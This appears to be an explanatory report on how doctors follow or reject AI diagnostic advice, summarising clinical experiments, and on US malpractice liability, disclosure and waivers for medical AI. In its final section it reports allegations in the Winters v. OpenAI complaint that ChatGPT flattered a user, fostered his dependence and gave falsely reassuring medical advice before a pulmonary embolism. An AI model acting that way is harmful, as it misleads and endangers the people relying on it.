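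These figures do not show how often radiologists miss AI errors in practice. The researchers invented the suggestions rather than using an AI. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, points out that an error rate of 12 in 40 is far higher than that of systems in clinical use, and that no patient depended on the readings. The total harm depends heavily on the error rate. The very experienced radiologists were right about 71% of the time across the 40 mammograms, but would have been right about 80% of the time if only one suggestion in 20 had been wrong and they had reacted in the same way. A clinic that looked only at average accuracy could then easily overlook how badly its radiologists did on the few mammograms where the software failed.

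The experiment also had no readings without a suggestion. The radiologists might have misjudged some of the 12 mammograms on their own, and correct suggestions probably helped them with others. The gap between the two columns therefore combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit of good advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that could separate the two. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, while wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were without AI.

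Software that fails to mark a woman's tumour may put her in more danger than software that suggests the wrong category. Sánchez reports an eye-tracking study in which ten British screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it.

In the earlier made-up example, the software misses six cancers among 10,000 women. A radiologist who performed like these readers would find about four of the six without the software, but only about two with it. The radiologist would still be a check on the software, but a much weaker one than a patient might imagine when told that a doctor also reads her scan. The study was small, and the researchers had deliberately filled the test set with AI errors, so the true loss could be quite different. AI could also help radiologists find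 enough of the other 54 cancers to outweigh this loss, as it seems to have done in the Swedish screening trial.

### Doctors using language models

Language models give doctors a diagnosis in fluent prose instead of a mark on an image. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested whether 44 doctors in Pakistan would notice when such a diagnosis was wrong. All had completed a 20-hour AI course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six invented patients and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

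Doctors who got unaltered AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those who got some wrong advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (plausible range 8.3 to 19.7). Doctors given unaltered advice chose the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given some wrong advice, an adjusted difference of 18.3 points.

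Those averages include three cases in which both groups saw the same advice. If the errors affected only the other three, the adjusted drop in correct first choices in those cases was about 37 points. Using the AI was optional, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of doctors in each group used it. The effect of reading a wrong recommendation may therefore be even larger. The trial compared wrong advice with good advice, so it can't show how either group would have done without ChatGPT.

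A Spanish experiment made that comparison in a setting closer to an ordinary appointment. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 family doctors talk to simulated patients voiced by a language model. In 140 of the 260 consultations, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and questions to ask. In the other 120, it ran in the background without showing the doctor anything. At the end of each consultation, the doctor could submit up to three diagnoses.

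Overall, after adjustment, the doctors' lists included the correct diagnosis 74.6% of the time with the assistant and 62.3% without it. The researchers had also recorded the hidden suggestions, so they could count how often doctors made the same mistakes as the AI without having seen its suggestions. The first row of the table comes from the study's published totals.

| | Suggestions visible | Suggestions hidden |
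|---|---|---|
| AI right: doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it | 73 of 89 (82%) | 47 of 73 (64%) |
| AI wrong: doctor's first diagnosis agreed with it | 29 of 51 (57%) | 19 of 47 (40%) |

When doctors saw a wrong AI suggestion, they made the same mistake in 57% of consultations. When the wrong suggestion was hidden, they still made that mistake in 40%, presumably because they were working from the same symptoms. The 57% therefore overstates how often the AI misled them. The difference of about 17 points was not statistically significant and could plausibly be as large as 37 points or slightly below zero.

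Doctors who avoided the AI's mistake could still get the diagnosis wrong. The published totals imply that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, doctors put the correct diagnosis first in about six of the 51 consultations where they could see the suggestion and about 14 of the 47 where it was hidden. The researchers did not test this difference, and the numbers are small. Still, few of these patients could safely have relied on their doctor to correct the AI.

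Cusacovich and colleagues chose difficult cases and barred the doctors from using other reference tools, so both the benefit and the number of errors could be smaller in ordinary practice. At least one of the researchers is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant. The AI seemed to help most with the hardest cases and to do slight harm with the easiest. However, the researchers defined difficulty by how badly doctors without AI had done on each case, so chance alone would tend to produce that pattern.

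Junior trainees may be more likely to miss AI errors. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology trainees in Turkey written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with a cancer risk estimate supposedly from AI. About half of the estimates were wrong by 33 to 80 percentage points. Trainees in their first three years chose the right next step in 77.3% of cases when the estimate was sound, but only 45.3% when it was wrong. Fourth- and fifth-year trainees' accuracy barely changed, from 90.7% to 89.3%. In the cancer cases, the junior trainees' accuracy fell from 92% to 48%.

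Surprisingly, fourth-year trainees coped much better than the very experienced radiologists did in the mammogram experiment, most likely because the trainees read descriptions instead of images. A trainee who reads that a lump has the typical features of cancer can see that this conflicts with an AI estimate of low risk, whereas a radiologist looking at a mammogram first has to decide what is there. The wrong estimates were also extreme, which probably made them easier to recognise. On a scale from 1 to 5, the older trainees' median confidence in the AI dropped from 5 to 1 when it was wrong, while the younger trainees' dropped only from 4 to 3.

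There is little evidence from real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which a chatbot assisted with some consultations. A computer did little better than chance at distinguishing the notes doctors wrote after those consultations from notes written without the chatbot. Diagnoses, tests and treatment plans also did not differ significantly with and without the chatbot. These results make it unlikely that doctors were routinely copying the chatbot, but they do not show whether doctors corrected it when it was wrong.

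### Why wrong advice is persuasive

Part of the explanation is anchoring, which means giving too much weight to the first figure or opinion one encounters. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured it in 28 people who work in pathology, most of them pathologists with over 15 years of experience. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with estimates from a working AI system. The weight they gave the AI can be written as:

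weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI estimate − first estimate)

If an expert first estimates 20%, sees the AI's estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the expert has given the AI's estimate a weight of 0.5. The study's average was 0.51 on a closely related measure. Giving advice that much weight is reasonable, because averaging two independent estimates usually reduces error. With AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they had no time limit.

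But averaging can do harm near a threshold. One form of genetic testing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells. If the true figure in the example is 20%, the expert began with the correct answer and ended on the wrong side of the threshold. In 67 of 560 assessments, experts crossed the threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38.

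Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies. That rate is a share of all 560 assessments, including the many in which the AI was on the correct side of the line, so the share of the AI's mistakes that experts adopted must be higher. However, experts might have changed some of their answers on a second look without AI, and no group repeated the task alone to show how many.

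Half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. Experts abandoned correct judgments equally often with and without it, 19 times each. But when they went wrong with the AI, their average error was 27.8 points under time pressure and 19.4 without it. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight when rushed. The same number of bad suggestions might therefore lead to larger mistakes in a busy clinic, although the difference in error is based on only 38 cases.

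Checking also takes effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI help. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work, and when they had a more favourable view of AI. Medical tools differ greatly in how much work it takes to check them. During a colonoscopy, a doctor can take a few seconds to look again at a spot the software has marked. To check a language model's diagnosis, she may have to work through the whole case, which is the work she hoped the AI would save her. Sánchez suggests that this could explain why AI has improved detection in images more reliably than it has improved open-ended diagnosis, but notes that nobody has tested the idea directly.

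Errors are harder to watch for when they are rare. Suppose a radiologist reads 5,000 mammograms a year with the made-up software. About 30 of the women have cancer, and the software misses three of them. To find those three, the radiologist would have to search thousands of unmarked images with full attention, and she may not learn about any she misses for a year or more. The experiments described above used error rates of roughly 30% to 50%, so they can't measure how rare errors affect attention. Frequent errors could also make participants more suspicious than they would be at work. If so, the experiments would exaggerate the total number of mistakes but underestimate how readily doctors accept each one.

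Doctors may also lose some of the skill they need to catch errors. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. When working without AI, the doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of colonoscopies in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. Other changes between the two periods could explain the fall. If AI did cause it, the more doctors used the software, the less able they would be to find what it overlooks.

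Wrong AI advice can mislead doctors even if they have no special faith in machines. In another experiment that Sánchez cites, doctors received the same wrong advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a human expert, and it harmed their accuracy to a similar extent. But a faulty AI tool can reach many more doctors than one colleague can, because it can give the same bad advice in every hospital that uses it.

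### Explanations, training and judging first

Hospitals could try to help clinicians notice errors by having the AI explain its answers. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, tested this with 101 American radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from text and images. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's answer in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The table gives ranges because the results depended on whether the explanation itself was correct.

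| What radiologists saw | Followed a wrong diagnosis | Followed a correct diagnosis | Change in accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25–31% | 81–90% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses | 63–80% | 75–88% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% | 91–94% | +12.2 points |

Radiologists did worst with the list of five possible diagnoses. They followed its first item most of the time even when it was wrong, although doctors routinely consider several diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that naming five options may have created an illusion of completeness.

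Step-by-step reasoning gave the best overall results, and the researchers conclude that it helps doctors identify errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw little or no explanation. They seem to have done better overall because they accepted more of the correct diagnoses, and because GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When the researchers looked only at cases where all three versions were equally right or wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. The explanations therefore made the AI more useful, but did not clearly make the radiologists better at catching its mistakes.

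Other research on explanations is mixed. Liu and colleagues report that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises earlier work with people in which explanations reduced over-reliance when they made checking the answer easier than solving the problem alone. An arrow pointing to a suspicious shadow could make checking easier in this way, but a persuasive paragraph about a rare disease probably couldn't.

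AI training is popular, but the evidence that it helps is limited. All 44 doctors in the trial by Qazi and colleagues had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether they would have done worse without it. It does show that 20 hours of training did not make them immune to bad advice. The evidence for medical experience is better. More experienced people relied less on the AI in the pathology study and were better at resisting its errors in both breast imaging experiments. Hospitals could therefore assign more experienced clinicians to check the AI's output.

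Dratsch proposed showing doctors how confident the AI is in each output, explaining its reasoning, and making doctors feel accountable for their decisions, but the mammogram experiment tested none of these. A confidence display could work well if the AI were usually unsure when it was wrong, because doctors would then know which outputs to check, but it would do harm if the AI were confidently wrong. The study of Turkish trainees provides little evidence about confidence displays, because the precise percentage shown with every case estimated cancer risk, not the AI's reliability. The younger trainees followed many of the wrong percentages, but every trainee saw them, so the study had no comparison group without them.

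Asking doctors to commit to a judgment before they see the AI's output is more promising. According to *Trusting the Tool*, this kind of requirement has reduced over-reliance in earlier experiments. It addresses anchoring because doctors form their opinion first, and it makes any disagreement with the software obvious. Liu and colleagues describe a similar method for supervising trainees, who explain their reasoning before seeing the AI's recommendation.

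Doctors who answer before seeing AI advice may still be willing to change their answers. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) showed 50 American doctors a video of a patient with chest pain. The doctors answered four questions, saw or requested advice from GPT-4 after each answer, and could then change that answer. Average scores rose from 47% to 65% among those who saw a white man and from 63% to 80% among those who saw a Black woman. The doctors readily changed their answers, usually for the better. But the study did not deliberately include wrong advice, so it can't show whether their first answers would have protected them from it.

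Asking clinicians to form an opinion before seeing the AI's output may also make the AI less helpful. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when doctors saw them early but had little benefit once doctors had formed their own hypotheses. That conflicts with the chest pain results, perhaps because the tasks differ. In mammography, radiologists could fairly easily read the images before viewing the software's marks, although they would lose some of the time that AI is supposed to save. This approach wouldn't work for sepsis alerts, because a nurse can't record a fresh opinion about every patient each time the software scans the ward.

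### Good advice that doctors reject

If doctors responded to this by distrusting AI, many patients would be worse off. Sánchez describes a colonoscopy trial with 685 patients in which live AI prompts raised the share of procedures where doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. The doctors had to accept the software's advice to get that benefit.

Doctors also fail to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex cases with their usual reference tools, and half of them could also use GPT-4. According to Sánchez's summary, the median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 scored 92% on its own. The doctors may have asked it poor questions or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions, but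 the trial did not show which.

Other experiments show more directly that doctors reject correct AI answers. In the Spanish consultations, doctors could see a correct suggestion 89 times, and in 16 of those cases they put a different diagnosis first. The American radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning rejected 6% to 9% of GPT-4's correct diagnoses, and those who saw the list rejected up to a quarter. In some settings, accepting wrong answers may be more common than rejecting correct ones. In *Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026), doctors ranked AI answers by how willing they were to rely on them. For one system, they put a wrong answer first 49 times and ranked a correct answer lower only five times. A low rank isn't quite a rejection, though, since another answer may have been better.

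Which of the two mistakes is more common depends on how accurate the AI is. The table shows what would happen in 100 cases if radiologists always rejected 8% of correct diagnoses and accepted 30% of wrong ones, roughly the rates with step-by-step reasoning.

| Accuracy of the AI | Correct diagnoses rejected | Wrong diagnoses accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| 95% | 7.6 | 1.5 |

With the weaker AI, radiologists would reject correct diagnoses about as often as they accepted wrong ones, but with the better AI they would do so five times as often. In practice they would probably learn to trust a better system more, so they would reject fewer correct diagnoses and accept more wrong ones. A general instruction to be sceptical would have the opposite effect.

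### What a clinic could truthfully say about clinician review

"A radiologist makes the final decision" is accurate if a radiologist does so. Many patients will hear it as a promise that the radiologist will catch the software's mistakes, and the evidence doesn't support that. Nor does it support telling patients that their doctor will follow whatever the computer suggests. A short and honest version for the woman with the mammogram might be:

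> Software marks areas of your mammogram that may need attention. A radiologist reads the images and makes the final decision. Radiologists correct some of the software's mistakes but not all, and they can overlook a cancer the software did not mark. In a large trial in Sweden, screening with AI still found more cancers than screening without it. A lump or another change in your breast is a reason to see a doctor even if your result is clear.

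This takes about half a minute to read. It gives her a reason to accept the software and a reason not to rely on it completely, and it ends with the one check she can do herself. A clinic that uses different software or has only one radiologist read each scan should add that the Swedish results may not apply to it.

The clinic should also describe what its radiologists do. "Your radiologist reads the images before seeing the software's marks" is more informative than "your radiologist reviews the software's findings", because it describes an opinion formed without the software. A clinic should call the radiologist an independent check only if its radiologists work this way. If a trainee does the first review, a patient might reasonably want to know whether a senior colleague also looks at the scan.

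A clinic could add its own figures, but it would have to choose them carefully. If it reported that radiologists disagree with the software in 2% of cases, that could mean the software is excellent or that the radiologists have stopped paying attention. The number of cancers that both the software and the radiologist missed would be more useful, although the clinic could count them only after they were discovered.

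For some tools, even an accurate statement that clinicians review the output would reassure patients about the wrong thing. A hospital could truthfully tell Mr Park that a nurse responds to every sepsis alert, but the software never sent one for him. The hospital would have to tell him instead whether, and how often, nurses check patients for sepsis when the software sends no alert.

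## Does disclosure shift liability, and would other liability rules do better?

Under American law, a patient who agrees to the use of AI after hearing that it can make mistakes mostly keeps her right to sue, though she may think she has given it up. How far she keeps it depends on what she sues over. Suppose the woman at the Texas clinic signed a form saying that software might help read her mammogram and could be wrong. The software did not mark a small tumour on her scan, the radiologist did not report it, and another doctor found the cancer a year later, after it had spread.

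### Three claims over one missed cancer

She could sue the clinic for lack of informed consent, arguing that it failed to tell her something material about the AI. Her signature on the form is a good defence, but she would probably have lost even without it. Like Cohen, law professor Sara Gerke explains in Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that consent law does not necessarily require doctors to disclose AI in most cases. Causation would also be hard to prove, since the radiologist missed the tumour too. The form therefore protects the clinic mainly against the claim that was least likely to succeed. Even that protection might fail if the clinic knew that the software often missed cancers in dense breasts like hers and told her only that the software could be wrong.

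Her second option is to sue for negligence. She would have to show that the radiologist's reading fell below the standard of a competent radiologist and that the delay made her illness worse. The form does not affect either question. Expert witnesses would look at the images and say whether a careful radiologist would have seen the tumour. She could also accuse the clinic of negligence if, for example, it had ignored reports that the software was missing more tumours since a scanner upgrade. Her agreement to the use of a tool that sometimes fails did not allow the clinic to ignore evidence of a fault.

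She could also sue the developer for selling a defective product. American law recognises defects in manufacturing, design and warnings, although courts have not settled whether software on its own counts as a product. The clinic's form makes little difference here either, because under the "learned intermediary" rule the maker of a drug or medical device normally has to warn the doctor, not the patient. If the developer's manual told the clinic about the weakness in dense breasts, the developer has a defence to the claim of inadequate warning. She could then use the same manual against the clinic, because the clinic knew of the weakness and should have allowed for it.

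| Claim | Usual defendant | What she must show | What her signed form changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of informed consent | Doctor or clinic | They withheld material information, and having it would have prevented the injury | Often defeats the claim |
| Negligence | Radiologist or clinic | Careless care made her illness worse | Ordinarily nothing |
| Defective product | Developer | A defect in the software made her illness worse | Very little, because the developer's warning to the clinic matters more |

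Telling someone about AI failures can shift liability, but mostly when the developer tells the hospital. California's SB 503, which will require developers to give hospitals a statement of known risks, may have this effect. Hospitals will get information they need, and will find it harder to claim they did not know about a weakness.

The defendants may blame each other. Terranova, Cestonaro and colleagues (2024), in *AI and professional liability assessment in healthcare*, hold those who trained or programmed the system responsible for an incorrect AI recommendation, possibly along with the organisation that bought it. They hold the doctor or hospital responsible for misinterpreting the AI's results. The missed tumour involves both kinds of error, so the woman may need one expert on mammograms and another on software.

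### Waivers and assumption of risk

Under a defence called assumption of risk, a person who knowingly and voluntarily accepts a danger may lose the right to sue if it harms her. The defence works well against a skier who falls on a steep slope, but much less well against patients. A patient who agrees to an operation with a 1% risk of paralysis can't sue just because she was unlucky. But she has accepted only the risk that remains when the surgeon is careful, not the risk of careless surgery.

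Pennsylvania's supreme court held in 2015 that a patient's consent is generally irrelevant when she sues only for negligence, and that evidence of it could confuse jurors by suggesting that she had consented to negligence. According to Midpage's *Brady v. Urbas*, the jury in that case had looked at the patient's consent forms during its deliberations and found for the defence. Litigation and Trial (2015), a lawyer's blog, reports that courts in other states, including Delaware in 2014, had also rejected this use of consent as a disguised form of assumption of risk.

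However, the Pennsylvania ruling still lets some of this information reach the jury. Weber Gallagher's *Pennsylvania Supreme Court Rejects Per Se Rule Excluding Evidence of Informed Consent* points out that a list of surgical risks may be relevant even if the patient's agreement is not. In Mitchell v. Shikora, a later case about a surgeon who cut a patient's colon, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court again separated consent from evidence of the risks, which may help establish the standard of care. A clinic could similarly argue that good software, used properly, still misses some cancers. The strength of that argument depends on the software's record and would be the same if the woman had signed nothing.

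A clinic could go further and ask patients to waive negligence claims in advance, but American courts usually refuse to enforce such waivers in medicine. In the best-known case, Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California (1963), a charitable research hospital made patients sign a release before admission. Justice Mathew Tobriner wrote that the agreement affected the public interest and that the release was invalid. Global Health and Human Rights Database's *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* explains that the hospital provided an essential service and patients were in no position to reject its terms. Patients given a registration form that mentions AI are in much the same position.

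The California Supreme Court has since limited waivers in another way. In a case described by the law firm Horvitz & Levy, a cyclist hit a pothole after signing a release. The court held that the release could not protect the city from a claim that it had breached a statutory duty meant to protect public safety. Patients might use this reasoning if a clinic breached a safety duty in one of the new AI laws, but they would first have to persuade a court that the law allowed them to sue.

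There are exceptions. In Schneider v. Revici (1987), a federal appeals court in New York allowed a doctor to argue that a cancer patient had expressly assumed the risk of an unconventional treatment she had chosen over surgery. A clinic might argue the same about a woman who opted out of AI that would have found her tumour, and its case would be much stronger if it had told her what she was giving up. Patients can also lose part of a claim through their own carelessness. Terranova and colleagues write that a patient who underestimates an AI system's recommendations, for example while monitoring a chronic illness, may be among those responsible.

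An invalid waiver can still deter a patient from suing if she believes it is valid. The legal scholar Meirav Furth-Matzkin found in an experiment that tenants who read unenforceable lease terms were much more likely to pay costs that the law put on the landlord. A patient who signed "I understand that AI can make mistakes" might similarly decide that she has no claim and never call a lawyer. Her case would never reach a court, so court decisions are a poor guide to how often this happens.

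### Does disclosure make professionals less careful?

Hatherley argues that doctors, hospitals and developers could use disclosure as a "buffer" against accountability when they use a system badly or too soon. Disclosure could also make bad uses socially acceptable, because a doctor who has mentioned the AI seems to have done her due diligence. Spector-Bagdady and London also reject consent as an excuse for faulty AI. They point out that hospitals do not base their standards for sterile operating rooms on each patient's choice.

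Negligence law gives some protection against this, since a clinic can't excuse a careless reading by pointing to a form. But Hatherley offers no evidence about how disclosure changes people's behaviour. Lawyers do seem to see disclosure as protection. In *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked eight American lawyers to analyse invented cases involving medical AI. According to the analysis of a case about a translation tool that leaked private data, asking for extra consent can preserve a patient's trust and make a lawsuit less likely, and the law expects less investigation from a doctor whose hospital requires the tool than from one who chose it. Both conclusions describe ways to reduce legal risk without making the tool safer, though neither shows that the doctor becomes less careful.

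The best-known evidence that disclosure can make advisers behave worse comes from an experiment in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005). Students estimated how much money was in jars of coins after seeing each jar briefly from a distance. Other students, who had looked more closely, advised them. The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimates were accurate and others more when the estimates were high. Some of the second group had to disclose how they were paid.

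Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed reason to aim high suggested about $20, and those who disclosed it suggested about $24. The estimators went about $3 below the advice when they did not know about the conflict and about $6 below when they did. Their extra caution did not offset the $4 increase in the advice, so disclosure made their estimates less accurate and they earned less money.

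Cain and his co-authors suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated. Advisers may have felt morally licensed to do so because they had given fair warning, and they may also have been making up for the scepticism they expected. In *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), the same researchers found more evidence for both explanations. They also found that people discounted biased advice better when they saw it next to unbiased advice. Seeing the two together is more like getting a second reading of a scan than reading a warning on a form.

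Later experiments show that the harmful effect depends on the situation. Church and Kuang (2009) also found that disclosure made advice more biased, but made it less biased when recipients could punish the adviser. In an experiment by Sah and Loewenstein (2014), advisers who had to disclose conflicts of interest often chose to avoid them, and gave better advice. Sah (2019) found that disclosure could reduce bias where it reminded advisers of a professional duty to put clients first, as in medicine. These findings suggest that disclosure is less likely to make doctors careless if patients can still sue them and professional standards remain strong.

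A conflict of interest also differs from an AI error. The advisers with the coins decided how far to exaggerate, while mammography software gives the same output whether or not the patient has signed a form. Any loss of care would have to come from people, such as a radiologist who looks less closely or a hospital that postpones an audit. They also have less reason to want a bad result than the advisers, who earned more when the estimators went wrong. A hospital does not normally profit from missing cancers, but it may profit from reading scans faster or charging for an AI review, and in those cases the comparison is closer.

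Someone who knows that an adviser wants a high estimate can at least adjust downwards, but a woman who knows that software can be wrong doesn't know whether her own result is too alarming or too reassuring. The experiments therefore make Hatherley's worry plausible but do not show that it is true of AI. Researchers could test it by having some clinics tell patients about their use of AI and others not, then comparing how carefully radiologists review the images, but nobody seems to have published such a test.

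### How mock jurors judge doctors who use AI

Few malpractice cases about AI have reached a jury, so researchers ask members of the public to judge invented ones. In a 2025 experiment published in NEJM AI by a team at Brown University, participants read about a patient who sued a radiologist for missing either bleeding in the brain or cancer. One case had 652 participants and the other had 682, and each person read one of five versions. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* gives the share who sided with the patient.

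| What participants read | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI found the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI found it, but half of its positive findings are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

Participants in a study judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed much more harshly if AI had found it than if no AI was used. When the AI had missed it too, they did not judge the radiologist significantly less harshly than one without AI unless they were also told the AI's error rate. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), lead researcher Michael Bernstein suggests that people tend to think AI gets everything right, and that they sympathise more with a radiologist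 who disagrees with it once they know it makes mistakes.

Telling jurors the error rate helped the radiologist in both cases, though less in the cancer case. This is partly reasonable, because a radiologist who ignores a warning that is wrong half the time has a better excuse than one who ignores a nearly perfect warning. But it matters which error rate jurors hear. The made-up mammography software described earlier finds 90% of cancers, and about 90% of its flags are false alarms. A patient's lawyer would want the jury to hear the first figure, and the radiologist's lawyer the second.

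The five versions did not differ in whether the patient had heard about the AI before her scan. The experiment therefore shows that an error rate can protect a doctor in court, but not that disclosing it to a patient does. A future study could tell some jurors that the patient had signed an AI disclosure. If they sided with her less often than other jurors did when the doctor was equally careless, that would be direct evidence of the buffer Hatherley describes and of the confusion that worried the Pennsylvania court.

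Jurors also seem to care about how the radiologist used the AI. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a 2026 study in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. In one version, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist then read it once. In the other, she read it before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The missed bleed and the patient's injury were the same in both versions. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. This gives hospitals a legal reason to have radiologists form an opinion before seeing the AI's output, and doing so may also help radiologists catch the AI's errors.

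Following AI's treatment advice may protect a doctor from liability even when the patient does badly. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, tested this with 2,000 American adults. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults and extended it to 1,358 German adults. They also included 248 German doctors because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Participants read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose chemotherapy dose harmed her. AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7.

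| AI's advice and doctor's response | Dose the patient received | American adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, rejected | Unusual | 4.74 | 5.31 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | Unusual | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 |

Both groups judged an unusual dose to be more reasonable when AI had recommended it. German adults showed no significant difference on this point. The AI's advice therefore seems to have protected the doctor somewhat, whatever the patient knew about it. The participants answered a survey and did not deliberate with other jurors or hear opposing experts, so a real trial might turn out differently.

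These results could encourage doctors to follow AI against their own judgment. Grayson Baird, who worked on both radiology studies, warns that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against" them. Patients then face extra tests and worry. With the made-up software, a radiologist who never overruled a flag would call back about 500 healthy women in every 10,000.

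### Contracts that move the cost

A contract between a hospital and a developer can't take away a patient's right to sue, because she never agreed to it, but it can determine who ultimately pays. Suppose a court awards the woman $1 million and finds the developer and clinic equally responsible. If the clinic has promised to cover the developer's losses, it may have to pay the whole amount. The developer, which could correct the software for every hospital, then has less reason to do so.

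Such terms predate the current AI boom. Koppel and Kreda (2009), writing in JAMA about electronic health records, described "hold harmless" clauses that protected vendors even when their software contributed to a patient's injury. The vendors reasoned that clinicians should notice and correct the software's errors. That reasoning looks weak for AI because doctors in experiments often followed wrong advice. It is even weaker if the vendor withholds information that clinicians need to find the errors.

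ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, suggests that health care organisations negotiate for the vendor to cover losses from invented AI output or missed emergencies. A large hospital group may be able to get such a term, but a small clinic may have to accept the vendor's standard contract.

Chatbot companies can put similar terms directly to users. OpenAI's 2025 terms barred American consumers from treating ChatGPT's output as a substitute for professional advice, and limited the company's liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous year, whichever was greater. A warning in the terms may help the company argue that a user was careless, but a court might refuse to enforce the liability limit after a serious injury. Tunkl concerned a hospital providing an essential service, and it is unclear how far its reasoning extends to a chatbot that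 people use voluntarily.

### Winters v. OpenAI

A California lawsuit could test whether a general warning is enough when a chatbot gives personal medical advice. Tech Justice Law's complaint, *Winters v. OpenAI, Inc* (2026), describes the experience of Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor who began using the GPT-4o version of ChatGPT in June 2024. The case has not gone to trial, and no court has found the allegations true.

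Winters alleges that ChatGPT told him he had dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that control functions such as blood pressure, and encouraged him to recover in a recliner. It allegedly reassured him about dizziness and, hours before his emergency, about tenderness in his groin. On 13 July 2025 he had a massive pulmonary embolism, with blood clots in both lungs. The complaint states that his doctors blamed his lack of movement and that one of them rejected the dysautonomia diagnosis.

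According to the complaint, ChatGPT advised Winters in October 2024 to consult a healthcare provider about a numb thigh. His lawyers allege that it gave such advice less often as he used it more, and eventually stopped. A label still stated that ChatGPT "can make mistakes" and that users should check important information. Winters argues that the label did not warn him about dangerous medical advice or emotional dependence, and that a proper warning would have made him more sceptical.

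That argument may be hard to prove. According to the complaint, people at his church thought he was "crazy" not to go to hospital, and his wife, a nurse, later pressed him to attend rehabilitation. OpenAI could argue that if their advice did not change his mind, a stronger label would not have either. Winters could reply that ChatGPT had encouraged him to discount their advice. OpenAI might also point out that emergency workers examined him in June and told him he appeared stable.

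His claim of defective design depends less on whether he would have obeyed a warning. He alleges that OpenAI built ChatGPT to flatter users, remember personal details and prolong conversations, and that it could have stopped dangerous medical conversations as it already blocked some copyright requests. ArentFox Schiff reports that he wants the court to order OpenAI to give fuller warnings, end conversations automatically in medical emergencies and stop ChatGPT from giving diagnoses or treatment advice. Ending conversations might protect users who ignore warnings, but a complete ban would also take useful advice away from people who can't easily see a doctor.

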